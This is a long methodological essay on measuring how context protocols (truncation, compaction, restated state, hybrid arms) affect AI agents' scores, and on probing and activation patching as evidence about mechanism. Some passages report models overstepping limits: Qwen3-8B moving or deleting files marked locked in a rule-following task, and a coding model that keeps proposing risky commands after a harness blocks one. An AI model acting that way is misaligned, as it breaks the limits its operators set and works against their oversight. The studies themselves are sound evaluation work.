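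The model may have played poorly because it was trained to predict how a game continues, and people who open with random moves are usually weak players. The random moves were both executed and recorded, so the model should have predicted weak moves to follow, even if it had learned more than superficial patterns and could handle new positions. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen describes a test of this idea with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. The probe had learned to tell strong players from weak ones, and it classed 99.4% of the players in the random-start games as weak.

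Karvonen then added a vector associated with strong play to the model's activations. The win rate after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering half of the loss, while the same change added less than three points in normal games. The model could therefore play those positions much better than it had. The other half of the loss could come from real difficulty with strange positions or from the crudeness of the intervention. A matched rebuilt arm might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the model had only learned to read lists of moves.

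Later work offers ways to present unfamiliar positions without a record of weak play. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a 270-million-parameter model on positions very different from its training data and found that it consistently chose valid moves. The paper also tested the model on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The model adapted its basic strategy but played worse than programs that search ahead.

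Training on random games would make random openings familiar, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) includes models trained on up to 10 million random games. It includes them because of earlier evidence that random games teach a model the rules better than expert games do. But such a model also learns to continue random games with more random moves, so its win rate wouldn't measure how well it understands the positions.

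### Easier tasks, impossible tasks and scores near the floor

Random moves can make a task easier, as when a move down or right from B2 brings the robot closer to the key. They can also make a task impossible, as when a push in Sokoban traps a box in a corner. Before running any policy, the evaluator should calculate L(s) for each new state, drop the unsolvable states from both arms, and compare the rest with undisturbed states that need the same number of moves. In games without a practical solver, the evaluator can use a strong reference policy to estimate how much the random moves changed the difficulty. In chess, for example, two engines of known strength could play each other from the same random positions.

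Too many random moves can lower the scores under both protocols to about that of a random policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy scores 60% under cumulative context and 75% under rebuilt context. After 20 random moves, it scores 12% and 13%, and a random policy starting from the same states scores 11%. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to one, but only because the policy now fails almost everywhere, so the comparison can't show whether the history still matters. Trying one, two, four and eight random moves would show where the scores start to collapse. The random policy needs to be scored again at each of these levels, since the random moves change its chances too.

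## Dividing the gap among its causes

Padding and same-state comparisons may show that a protocol gap has more than one cause, such as the history's length and content. An evaluator can find out how much each contributes by running *hybrid arms*, which start from one protocol and change one component at a time.

| Hybrid arm | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative context plus a restatement of the current state | Plain cumulative context | What the policy loses by having to work out the state from a long record |
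| Rebuilt context plus the policy's own notes | Plain rebuilt context | What the policy gains from conclusions and plans that the state doesn't include |
| Compaction in place of truncation | Truncation at the same length limit | What the policy gains from old information that a summary can preserve |

Two of these hybrids add text, so they need a control with neutral text of the same length.

*Restated information.* *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) used hybrids of this kind to study two models that are now old. It split each task's instructions into pieces and compared five ways of presenting them:

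| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instructions in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final turn that repeats them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

For GPT-4o, the final restatement recovered about half of the 33.9 points lost. The remaining loss can't come from scattered instructions, because the last message contains every piece. The same pieces without the earlier conversation scored 90.9, so keeping that conversation in the context lowered the score by about 14 points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that restating can recover more in conversations where a system searches documents for evidence. Repeating the earlier turns could close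 most or all of the gap there, as long as the repeated text also worked as a search query.

### Supplying the exact state at every step

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the effect of restating the state during long runs. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without written reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote a running count, copied the code, added two numbers and flagged any code it had seen before. Its answers stayed in the context.

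The count was never wrong in 20 runs, but it failed in all 20 when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The sums and codes showed no detectable change. The harness didn't keep old blocks in the history, so the input at step 100 was only about 14% longer than without any blocks.

To find out what the count depended on, Serval added 10 to one count in the model's recorded answers. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message also began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

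A further experiment put the irrelevant block before each record for 200 steps and varied what came after the block:

| Added after the irrelevant block | Runs with a counting error, out of 20 | Share of counts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| The exact count, at every step | 0 | 0% |
| The exact count once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |

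The neutral text shows that the reminder didn't work just by adding length. A single reminder was much less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. The reminder's wording may also have acted as an instruction. The test software always had access to the right count, which a real harness might not.

Restating only part of the state can make a policy worse at tracking another part. When Serval listed the codes that had already appeared, the error rate for flagging repeated codes fell to about a quarter of what it was, but the count went wrong in every run. A single overall score would have mixed these two effects, so an evaluator should score each part of the task separately.

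### Deleting the history once the state is known

In Serval's runs, the history stayed in the context alongside the reminder. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, went further and deleted it. They gave language models three kinds of perfect help, which they call *oracle interventions*:

- *planning* adds the next small task on an optimal route;
- *state tracking* adds an exact description of the current state;
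- *history pruning* deletes the earlier steps.

The experiment covers six of the eight possible combinations, because pruning the history without state tracking would leave the model unable to work out the state. Three of the six go step by step from cumulative to rebuilt context: the history alone, the history with the state, and the state alone. Adding the state shows how much performance the model loses when it has to track the state itself. Deleting the history then shows whether the history helps or hurts a model that already has the state.

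| Game | Task | Effect of the interventions |
|---|---|---|
| ListWorld | Remove items from a list from left to right, as their positions shift | Pruning helped most |
| TreeWorld | Search a tree for a particular node | State tracking helped most |
| GridWorld | Cross a grid while avoiding holes | Planning helped, pruning hurt and state tracking made little difference |

On average across the games, pruning helped Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. Rakhsha and colleagues gave the larger models longer tasks to keep starting scores similar, so task length may explain part of the apparent effect of model size.

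Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that pruning hurt in GridWorld because models there benefit from knowing where they have come from.

They also found that models did worse when the worked examples in the prompt didn't match the format of the help, so they wrote matching examples for each combination. Without matching examples, a hybrid arm could score badly because its format is unfamiliar, even if the added information is useful.

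### Information the policy can't observe again

Deleting history lowers performance only a little if the policy can recover what it needs from the environment. Lencevicius tested this with 200 synthetic episodes in which the model sees a fact, goes through routine steps and later has to choose that fact from ten options. Truncation to 24,000 tokens removes the fact before the model needs it. Each episode has two versions, only one of which lets the model use a step to look the fact up again.

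These are the numbers of correct choices out of 200:

| Model and protocol | Lookup available | No lookup |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, full history | 200 | 200 |
| gpt-6-luna, truncated | 200 | 15 |
| claude-haiku-5-5, full history | 198 | 200 |
| claude-haiku-5-5, truncated | 200 | 0 |

Truncation lowered gpt-6-luna's score by 92.5 percentage points when the fact was permanently deleted, and did not lower it when the model could look the fact up (90% interval for the difference, 89.5 to 95.5). Lencevicius points out that the test's design guarantees the large loss, because no policy can recall a deleted fact. The more informative result is that both models looked the fact up when they could.

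Claude-haiku-5-5 scored 0 because it declined to choose an option, while gpt-6-luna scored 15 because it usually guessed and was right about as often as chance. The difference in scores therefore reflects how the models handle missing information, not how much they lost.

Success rates also don't measure the cost of truncation. When the fact could be looked up, truncated runs of gpt-6-luna used fewer tokens than runs with the full history but cost about four times as much. Dropping old turns changes the beginning of the input, so the provider can't reuse its earlier computation at a discount.

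Hybrid arms recovered part of the loss. Without a lookup, inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success under truncation from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes still held the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and it chose correctly in all of them, so the problem was what it wrote down rather than how it used its notes.

In an exploratory arm, a summary replaced the dropped turns and the model could take notes. The model succeeded in 43% of episodes when it was shown the fact and in 92% when it worked the fact out from clues. This suggests that models may record their own conclusions more reliably than facts they have only read.

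Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in a more realistic setting in *CompAct-Bench*. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of 12 models compact the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

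| Progress when the run stopped | Web search, with a summary | Coding, with a summary | Coding, with neither history nor summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent's edits remain in the files, so later summaries have less to preserve. At the 75% point, an agent with no history succeeded 71.9% of the time starting from the partly edited files and 15.6% starting from the original ones. Web search evidence usually exists only in the context, and it accumulates as the run goes on.

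Chen and colleagues allowed the search agent only as many actions as the original run had left, which gave it little room to repeat its searches. A step limit can therefore effectively prevent an agent from recovering information that is still observable.

The tight budget also makes the 56.7% figure harder to interpret. An agent that has solved a task three times might still fail on a fourth attempt with no spare actions. To measure how much of the loss comes from compaction, an evaluator should compare agents that continue from the summary with agents that continue from the full history on the same budget.

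*You don't need long context* (2026) suggests another useful hybrid, in which the harness keeps the complete record outside the context and gives the agent a tool for reading selected parts of it. If this arm scores as well as the arm with cumulative context, the policy needs access to the history but doesn't need all of it in its input.

### Why the order of changes matters

In an invented example, a policy scores 0.80 with a short context and no history, and 0.40 with a long context full of history. To find how much of the 0.40 gap comes from length and how much from content, the evaluator tests two hybrids, a long context containing only neutral text and a short context containing a condensed history.

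| | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Long context | 0.65 | 0.40 |

If the evaluator adds length before content, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.65 to 0.40, so length accounts for 0.15 and content for 0.25. If the evaluator adds content before length, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.50 to 0.40, so content accounts for 0.30 and length for 0.10. Both calculations are correct, and averaging them gives 0.125 for length and 0.275 for content.

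The answers differ because the causes *interact*: the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Changing the length alone lowers the score by 0.15 and changing the content alone lowers it by 0.30, a total of 0.45, but changing both lowers it by only 0.40. One possible reason is that some tasks fail under either change, so adding the two separate effects counts those failures twice.

Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, recommends reporting this overlap as a separate term:

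0.40 = 0.15 (length alone) + 0.30 (content alone) − 0.05 (interaction).

Averaging over the two orders divides the interaction equally, which lowers each cause's share by 0.025. Biewen proves that every order gives the same shares only when all the interactions are zero.

The averaging method extends to any number of components. Let f(S) be the score when the set of components S is switched on. The average contribution of component j among n components is

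C_j = Σ_S [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j, and k is the number of components in S. This is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, applied to problems such as dividing up the causes of inequality.

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together. The contributions add up to the total, the order of the components doesn't matter, a component that never affects the score gets zero, and the rule is linear in the score. The disadvantage is that the number of arms doubles with each added component, so three components require eight arms and five require 32.

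An average can also hide interactions between causes, which may be the most useful finding. Suppose a policy needs two facts from its history, and restoring both raises its score by 0.40 while restoring either one alone does nothing. The averaging rule credits each fact with 0.20, which hides the policy's need for both. *CO-GRAFT* (2026), which divides the benefits of training a search agent among the agent's four roles, makes the same point. Its interaction terms show which roles produce gains together, whereas its Shapley values give only one number per role.

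*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components (tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) on question answering with an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tools, planning and self-reflection raised the score by 0.094. Its average contribution was +0.028, which doesn't show that its effect can change sign depending on the other components present.

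The reversal may not be real, however. It comes from one run of 100 questions per combination. In that run, tools, planning, structured reasoning and self-reflection together scored 0.254, but the same combination averaged 0.170 over ten runs. With this many combinations, a striking interaction is weak evidence until repeated runs confirm it.

### Lencevicius's decomposition of the ARC-AGI-3 gap

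Lencevicius applied a sequence of hybrid arms to the large published gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash played four of the benchmark's public games under four configurations:

| Configuration | At the length limit | Invited to take notes | Earlier reasoning | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Drop old turns | Yes | Removed | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
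| Compaction with notes | Summarise | Yes | Removed | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Compaction without notes | Summarise | No | Removed | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter | Summarise | No | Kept | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

The total gap is 71.83 − 9.24 = 62.59 points. Dividing each change in the average by that gap gives its share, calculated here from the unrounded averages:

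- replacing truncation with compaction: (63.08 − 9.24) / 62.59 = 0.860
- removing the invitation to take notes: (36.32 − 63.08) / 62.59 = −0.427
- keeping the model's earlier reasoning: (71.83 − 36.32) / 62.59 = 0.567

The shares add up to 1, but they aren't ordinary fractions of the gap. Removing the invitation lowered the score by about 27 points, and keeping the reasoning then raised it by about 36. Compaction with notes was already within 9 points of Provider Adapter. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore have much the same effect, since either can preserve the model's conclusions when the context is summarized. In that case, the share for reasoning would be much smaller if it were added while the model was still taking notes.

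Lencevicius didn't run that order. The experiment covers four of the eight on/off combinations of the three components, so averaged shares can't be calculated.

Some of the shares are based on little evidence. The large effects of notes and reasoning come entirely from two games, FT09 and CD82. In SB26, compaction raised the score from 5.44 to 100, and the later changes made no difference. In R11L, the model did badly under every configuration.

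Replacing one run in FT09 changed the result considerably. The original run of compaction without notes ended when the model's summaries came back empty, and under the original rules its score of 71.43 would have stood. After seeing that result, Lencevicius raised the summary limit and ran the game again, and the new run scored 18.06. Using the original run instead would change the share for reasoning from 0.567 to 0.354 and the share for removing the notes from −0.427 to −0.214. Lencevicius had registered a prediction before the experiment that retained reasoning would account for at least half of the gap, which holds only with the new run.

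Repeated runs can differ just as much even when the rules stay the same. Two runs of FT09 under Standard scored 58.17 and 18.11, a difference of 40 points. Each configuration has only one counted run per game. Lencevicius chose the four games partly because their published gaps were at least 20 points, so the shares may not apply to games where the two harnesses score about the same.

Compaction's share of the gap is the best supported. The replaced run doesn't affect it, and counting the other FT09 run under Standard would lower it only from 0.860 to about 0.83. Compaction also raised the score in all four games. When Lencevicius resampled the games, the 90% interval for compaction's share ran from 0.541 to 1.000, while the interval for reasoning ran from 0.000 to 0.960. With only four games, these intervals are very rough. The step that added compaction also raised the length limit from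 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, so the higher limit may account for part of compaction's share.

The share of the gap attributed to reasoning has a similar problem, because Provider Adapter also uses the provider's own message format. The model gave 22 replies without a usable action under compaction with notes, 17 under compaction without notes, and none under Provider Adapter. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the format.

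Lencevicius also looked at where in a game the gap arises, using the benchmark's published runs of the same model on 25 games. Standard cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (levels 1 and 2) and 15 of the 26 deep levels (level 4 onwards), while Provider Adapter cleared 47 of 50 and 63 of 75. Because a run ends at the first level it fails to clear, these rates mostly reflect where the runs stopped, and they give little evidence that losing history matters more as a game goes on.

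A firmer decomposition would be affordable. Lencevicius's 21 ARC-AGI-3 runs cost about $508. At the same average price, running all eight combinations five times on each of four games would cost about $3,900. The evaluator could then average over every order and separate the interactions from run-to-run variation, but should also include games that weren't chosen for their large gaps.

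## Deciding what the results show about the policy's mechanism

Lencevicius's decomposition showed which parts of a context protocol changed the score, but it could not show what the network did with each context, because different internal computations can lead to the same actions. Scores alone therefore can't support a claim about the mechanism, and how much more evidence is needed depends on the claim.

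| Claim | What a protocol gap alone supports | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on the protocol | The claim itself, for this policy, these tasks and these settings | Enough paired runs to rule out chance |
| The policy lacks the ability | Only that the policy does worse under one protocol | Failure under every reasonable protocol, including the training format, with all the necessary facts in the context |
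| The policy cannot recover from errors | Nothing directly, since the gap may have other causes | Failure in runs that restart from recoverable error states, both with and without the error in the record |
| The policy tracks state internally | Nothing, especially if the better protocol supplies the state | Correct actions when the context contains only the history, and internal evidence that the network represents the state and uses it |
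| The policy plans | Nothing | Internal evidence that the network represents possible future actions, evaluates them and acts on the result |

### What the scores leave open

A low score under cumulative context doesn't show that the ability is absent. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave language models a small file system and asked them to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. A background job occasionally toggled the lock on a random file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The models had to work that out from the history, which stayed in the context throughout.

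When Qwen3-8B gave commands directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When the same weights reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. An evaluator who ran only the direct version might have concluded that the model couldn't keep track of locks. The results with reasoning refute that, although the model may still be unable to do the task reliably without writing anything down. A claim that a policy lacks an ability has to specify the conditions, and an untried protocol could always refute it.

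A high score under rebuilt context doesn't show that the policy tracks state internally, because the harness did the tracking. In Şenol's stock-keeping conversations, for example, an exact solver kept the ledger. To find out whether a policy can track the state itself, the evaluator has to withhold the state and provide only the history.

A low score under rebuilt context doesn't rule out state tracking either, because a policy can have the correct state and still act badly. Mouseli and Moayedi added an accurate table of the locks just before the command in 400 saved prompts. Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 48.8% without the table and 5.8% with its own reasoning. It also attempted many more moves with the table, so its violations rose from 21 to 32.

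A policy can use its history and still score the same with and without it, because the history may help in some cases and hurt in others. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with notes that Qwen3-8B had written earlier about whether a file was locked. In 75 cases, the note correctly described the file as locked, and keeping it in the context reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3. In another 75, the note described the file as unlocked but a later event had locked it, and keeping the note raised unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The two effects largely cancelled in the total, which was 29 unsafe moves without the notes and 34 with them.

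A same-state comparison would detect such effects. But Zhang and colleagues found in their audit that a changed action does not by itself show that the history guided the policy to the right choice.

If padding leaves the score unchanged, that rules out length as the cause, but identifying which other cause operates still requires a separate control for each.

Mouseli and Moayedi used such controls to find out why reasoning helped. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots gave no benefit, so the extra tokens weren't responsible. Reasoning from a different episode didn't help either, although it had the right style. They then built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version, but it did in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning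 written for the unlocked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed affected the move in at most two pairs, so the model was acting on what the reasoning said.

### Claims about weights and claims about systems

One objection to this exercise is that a policy always acts under a protocol. Its deployed behaviour includes the effects of that protocol, so there is no "true" ability behind it to discover. Yi and Song (2027) come close to this view in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, where they argue that a harness is more than infrastructure and shapes what an agent believes about its task.

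The objection is right that no score exists without a protocol. But the weights determine how the score changes from one protocol to another, and that pattern is a fact about the weights. Claims about weights and claims about complete systems simply need different comparisons:

| Subject of the claim | What changes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of the protocol | The protocol | J(π, g₁) − J(π, g₂) |
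| The effect of different weights | The weights | J(π₁, g) − J(π₂, g), repeated for several protocols g |
| Two complete systems | Both | J(π₁, g₁) − J(π₂, g₂) |

A company choosing between two agents needs to compare the complete systems. A researcher who claims that training taught a model to recover from errors needs to compare how the weights from before and after training perform under the same protocol.

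A claim about the policy's mechanism is about its weights, but it also has to specify what kind of context the policy receives. The same network might work out the state from the history in one context and copy it from the prompt in another, so "the policy tracks state internally" is incomplete on its own.

### Probing and activation patching

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, distinguishes techniques that read a network's internal activations from techniques that change them. Probing reads activations, so it can show that they contain information, but not that the network uses it. *Activation patching* changes activations by copying them from one run into another, which tests whether they affect the output.

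Suppose the robot is on C1 in two runs of the grid game, in the version that hides whether the robot holds the key. The history includes the pick-up in run A but not in run B, so going up is right only in run A. If a probe can distinguish the two runs, the network's activations contain information about the key.

To test whether the network uses that information, the evaluator saves the activations from run A. The evaluator then repeats run B, but replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the policy now tends to go up, those activations influence its choice. With x as the log-probability of going up, the share of the difference that the patch transfers is

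R = (x_patched − x_B) / (x_A − x_B).

R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it makes the policy as likely to go up as it was in run A.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because the probe may detect something simpler than the state. Mouseli and Moayedi's probes identified the locks in Qwen3-8B with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, but a classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.77. A probe's success may also not extend beyond familiar cases. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a linear decoder found substantial information about cause and effect in a language model's last layer, but scored only 0.583 on records with changed delays, where guessing would score 0.5.

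Mouseli and Moayedi then used patching to compare the model's answer about whether a file was locked with its next command after the same history. In Qwen3-8B, patching the activations across the history transferred up to 57% of the difference for the command, much more than for the answer. The answer depended mainly on activations at the words of the question. Asking an agent about the state may therefore reveal little about the information it acts on.

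The model's mistakes fit this result. In the direct runs, 106 of the 112 violations involving log files concerned files that were explicitly described as locked in the history and whose locks no later event had changed. Qwen3-8B's answers about such locks in the saved prompts were almost all correct.

Patching has limits too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that results can depend on which prompts researchers compare, how much of the network they patch and how they measure the output. A positive result shows that some activations contributed to an output in that set-up, but it doesn't show the whole algorithm that produced it.

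Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions, just as changing one part of a protocol at a time can. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared patching two places separately and together in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as visible when they patched both places together. But interactions aren't always large. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, changing one component altered the effect of another by only 2.62% in the median run.

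A patch that changes one of an agent's actions also changes the rest of the run. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends continuing the run after an intervention, since measuring only the change in a single output may miss the intervention's effect on the outcome.

### Correct answers without a running state

Even if a policy answers correctly when given only the history, it may not be updating a representation of the state at each step. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models a description of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions that added, removed or moved objects. The prompt ended with a question about what one box contained.

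They trained two kinds of probe on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word. Probes for which box each object was in scored below 0.3 on objects mentioned in the prompt, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about scored nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. The model apparently collected the relevant facts once the question identified the box, rather than maintaining a full list of every box's contents.

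A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may store the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read. But Tang and colleagues also looked at other positions in the prompt and used patching to trace how the model produced its answers. They found that the model handled removals with a signal that suppressed the removed object's name everywhere, not just for the box it was removed from. From this they predicted mistakes that existing tests had missed, and they confirmed that the model made them.

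An evaluator who claims that a policy "tracks state" should therefore say whether the policy keeps an updated state throughout the run or works out the relevant part when needed. The difference could matter if the protocol truncates the context, because a policy that gathers facts only when it needs them may fail once the original instructions are gone, even though it answered every earlier question correctly.

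### Telling planning from behaviour that resembles it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) show how much evidence a claim about planning needs. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using the evaluations to guide action. They studied a network trained to play Sokoban. The network is recurrent, so it carries an internal memory from one step to the next.

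Probes given the network's activations predicted where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. They did much better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan by building levels with a short and a long route and altering the activations to represent the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the longer route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For pushing a box along a longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. These interventions are strong evidence that the represented routes influence the agent's actions. The evidence that the agent evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it consists mainly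 of examples in which the agent appears to abandon a bad route.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer whose behaviour also suggests planning. It was trained to choose the best action in an unfamiliar maze, using a record of earlier exploration as its context. In a five-by-five grid, it did almost as well as possible after finding the reward once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

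Fang and Rajan tested two standard explanations. One was that the network had learned the *value* of each square, meaning the reward expected from there. If so, a linear decoder should recover that value from the network's activations. The decoder worked in the grid, but the decoded values matched straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed to reach it. In branching mazes, the values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't enough to guide a long route.

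If the network instead planned a path when choosing each action, it should need the records of places along that path. Fang and Rajan measured how strongly each record influenced the choice and found that the important ones were for places near the current position and the goal. They then blocked the network's access to the records of places in between at the moment of choice, and it still chose correctly.

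The proposed strategy is different for each kind of maze. In the grid, the network works out coordinates from the exploration record, calculates the angle from its position to the goal, and moves in that direction. In the branching maze, moving back towards the root is the best choice almost everywhere, and only 6 of the 127 positions call for a left or right branch. As the network processes its history, it marks the records that lie on the route to the reward. When it reaches one of those six positions, it looks up the marked record and takes the correct branch.

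This is good evidence against path planning at the moment of choice, but it doesn't rule out all planning. The marks seem to spread outwards from the reward, which resembles working out a route in advance. Fang and Rajan also relied on decoding and on blocking attention, and didn't copy activations between runs, so their account of how the network uses the angle remains a hypothesis. The study supports the narrower claim that the network internally represents its position relative to the goal and needs the records that provide this information.

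It also shows that a history can hold intermediate results as well as facts. The network stores these results in the activations of earlier records as it processes them, so deleting a record removes both the original fact and whatever the network had calculated from it.

### Adapting to an unfamiliar machine

A similar question arises in robot control. In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart without giving it the masses or the pole's length. Its context began with up to 50 steps of the cart and pole moving freely, from which a policy should be able to infer these quantities. The researchers varied the context length and tested the model early and late in training.

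After longer training and with 50 steps of context, the transformer policy balanced 86% of carts similar to those in its training. But a fixed controller designed for the average cart balanced 78% without context, so most of that success doesn't require adaptation. The results on lighter carts with shorter poles are better evidence of adaptation. The fixed controller balanced none of these carts, while with a long context the policy balanced a larger share of them than of the familiar carts.

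The late version also balanced some carts with only one step of context. Smith and colleagues point out that one step can't determine two masses and a length, so the policy must have learned a default way of acting. The early version balanced no carts with one step and improved as the context grew, which suggests it depended more on adaptation.

They also trained a version on expert demonstrations without small random disturbances. With 50 steps of context, it succeeded only 5% of the time. The clean demonstrations contained too few corrections near the balanced position, so the policy couldn't recover from its own small errors. An evaluator who tested only this version might have blamed the architecture or the context for a problem with the training data.

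These results support the claim that performance depends on the context protocol, and they suggest that the policy adapts to each cart, but they don't show how. The context was a sliding window, so after 50 steps it contained only the policy's own recent control and none of the free movement. The benefit of a longer window could therefore come from seeing more of either one.

Smith and colleagues didn't probe or patch the network. To test whether the policy estimates the pole's length internally, a researcher could look for the length in its activations and then copy those activations from a run with a long pole into a run with a short one. If the policy uses the estimate, the force it applies should change to suit the longer pole.

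### What multi-turn training improves

Testing the claim about recovery requires different evidence. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. They took states from both models' runs and, at each state, sampled 16 actions from each model given the same history. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, they calculated the exact value of each action. In a coding task, they measured how many tests the code passed.

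| | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states where the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training clearly improved the steps just after an error, but not the average single step. The trained model also did relatively better later in a run, so its advantage depended on having enough turns. With the full number of turns in FrozenLake, it solved 72.4% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 61.6% before training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7%, slightly below the original model's 30.3%.

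Because both models started from the same error states, this is direct evidence that the trained weights recover better under that protocol. However, each error came from inserting a wrong action, which changed both the state and the record, as in the ALFWorld replays by He and colleagues. The trained model might therefore be better at escaping bad states or just less likely to copy a bad action.

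Zhu, Jin and colleagues also analyze "mechanisms", but they use the models' output probabilities, not their activations. The trained model's individual actions were still fairly plausible under the original model, but its complete successful runs were much more probable under the trained model than under the original. They suggest that training makes the model better at combining plausible steps into long runs.

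The probabilities only weakly support that explanation. On average, any model gives its own outputs a higher probability than a different model does, and small differences add up over a long run. The comparison of error states is much better evidence of what training improved, though it doesn't show what changed inside the network.

### How a harness changes reported beliefs

Yi and Song gave one model coding tasks under six harnesses, keeping its weights fixed. One harness showed everything that happened, while another blocked risky commands and reported doing so. At each stage the model reported its progress, the likely cause of any failure, the constraints on the task and its next action. It then predicted how these would change over several imagined steps.

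The reports differed substantially between harnesses, and the final success rate often didn't reflect those differences. Yi and Song compared the harness that showed everything with the one that blocked risky commands on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement about the type of failure rose from 0.4 after three imagined steps to 0.8 after five.

The differences in forecasts were also related to the actions the model recommended. Yi and Song compared 840 pairs of reports and sorted the recommended actions into six broad types. The types differed in 28.0% of the pairs with the most similar forecasts and 59.5% of those with the least similar. Blocking a risky command didn't necessarily change what the model tried to do. In command-line tasks, the model proposed another risky command of the same kind within three steps in 42 of 60 cases.

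In the longer forecasts, the score for disagreement about the exact next action was always at its maximum, so it couldn't distinguish a small effect of the harness from a large one. Like a same-state comparison, this method needs a baseline from repeated runs under one harness.

The study supports the claim that behaviour depends on the protocol, even where success rates are equal. It doesn't establish that the model tracks state internally, because the "beliefs" are written reports. Mouseli and Moayedi's patching results call for caution because their model's answers about the state relied on different parts of the context than its actions did. A stronger test would copy activations from a run under one harness into a matched run under another, then check whether both the reported belief and the next action change.
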